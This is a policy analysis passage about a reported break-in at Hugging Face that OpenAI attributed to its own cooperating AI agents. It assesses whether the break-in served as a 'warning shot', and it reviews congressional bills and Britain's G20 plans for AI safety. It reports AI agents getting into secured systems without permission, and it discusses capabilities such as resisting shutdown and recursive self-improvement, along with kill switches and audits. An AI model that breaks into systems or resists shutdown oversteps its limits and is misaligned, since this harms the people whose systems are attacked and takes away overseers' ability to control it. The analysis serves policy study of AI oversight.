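More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. This could give Congress information about the next accident from sources besides the developer, though members would be relying on what their contacts chose to tell them.

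Congress may act sooner on exports of AI chips than on accidents. A security scandal at Nvidia in November increased support for restricting chip sales to China, and lawmakers could add parts of existing bills to the annual defence law. The scandal differed greatly from the break-in, but it fits Kingdon's account because lawmakers already had proposals and a bill to attach them to.

### Britain's plans for the G20

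Mediafax reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI safety a priority of the country's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek an international agreement based on four safeguards. These include human control over what AI does, openness about possible risks, and independent checks. At the Doha Forum, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called the risks potentially catastrophic and said that a model released anywhere could create danger everywhere.

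*When have warning shots led to international* found that a disaster is more likely to lead to an agreement when countries already have a suitable institution, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments have compatible interests, and solutions are ready. The cause of the Hugging Face break-in was clear because OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Unlike Chernobyl, the break-in did not do obvious harm across several countries.

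Three of the conditions depend more on governments than on the incident. The G20 can bring leaders together, but it has no technical staff like the nuclear agency's, who could draft a treaty within months. Trump's opposition to measures that might slow AI is another obstacle. The four safeguards are still principles, so leaders could agree to human control without deciding what a company must do to keep it. Independent checks would be a more useful starting point if Britain can persuade countries to specify who does the checking and what access the checkers get.

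Even a severe accident can lead to a weak agreement. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, yet countries agreed to a non-binding action plan. Britain might do better to seek a modest agreement that countries can strengthen later, as they did with the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

### The break-in and the eight criteria

Only two of the eight criteria in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* clearly apply to the Hugging Face break-in. The judgements below are rough, and some would differ for experts and the public.

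| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Timely | Probably | People could still stop the systems and change how companies test them |
| Visceral | Mostly no | Nobody was hurt and the public lost no essential service |
| Sudden | Partly | OpenAI's disclosure was sudden, but important details emerged over three months |
| Unexpected | Partly | It surprised many people, but some researchers had warned of such events for years |
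| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI said its own models were responsible |
| Producing backlash | Partly | Some people wanted to slow AI, while others wanted more AI for defence |
| Response available | Partly | Bills existed or followed quickly, but lawmakers have not agreed on one |

The break-in's main strength as a warning shot was that nobody had to argue for years about whether AI was involved. With a pandemic, that dispute would be the main weakness. The break-in's main weakness was that most people felt no harm comparable to the petrol shortages that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack.

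Whether the break-in was unexpected depends on the audience. Critics who blamed the weakened safeguards could see it as an ordinary testing failure, and people who had predicted such behaviour also had little reason to change their minds. People who knew something about AI but had not expected agents to work together in this way could learn the most from it.

The last criterion also depends on whether governments have already tried the easy options and found that they do not work. With AI, they have only begun to try them. If a serious accident happens despite the White House accord, supporters of compulsory rules will have a stronger argument than they had in July. But trying voluntary measures first could also delay effective rules, because companies can always ask for more time to show that the measures work.

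The mixed result fits what happened, with many proposals but no new federal safety law. This is weak support for the criteria because anyone applying them after the event already knows the outcome. A better test would score several possible accidents in advance and compare the scores with what governments do.

### Whether the measures would work on more capable systems

Better isolation and security are sensible responses to the break-in, but they may not be enough for systems that are much better at finding weaknesses. The table compares how each measure would work against an incident like the one in July with how it might work against more capable systems.

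| Measure | An incident like the break-in | More capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's repairs | Make it less likely | Help only if security improves as fast as the agents do |
| Vetting before release | Would miss a model used only inside a company | Could find dangers in models that companies plan to release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | May not cover it | Helps while people can still shut the system down |
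| FRONTIER Act | Would require incident reports and allow orders about internal use | Could restrict development before a catastrophe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Depends on how the law applies its definition | Aims to prevent the most dangerous systems |

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Trahan's new version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These provisions matter because a dangerous system might appear inside a company before it has any customers.

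Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Democratic Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency had protections in place. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. The definition could already cover some existing models if any one of these abilities were enough, but if all were required, regulators might have to wait until a system could resist their attempts to shut it down.

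Other bills would make companies liable when their agents hack someone. This could give companies a reason to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face, since the victims could sue. Liability is less useful against an existential catastrophe, because no court could compensate the victims.

Regular independent evaluation would be more flexible, because evaluators could look for different dangers in each new model. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful and their behaviour gets harder to understand. Evaluators would therefore need access to both internal and released models, and enough time to test them before companies deploy them.
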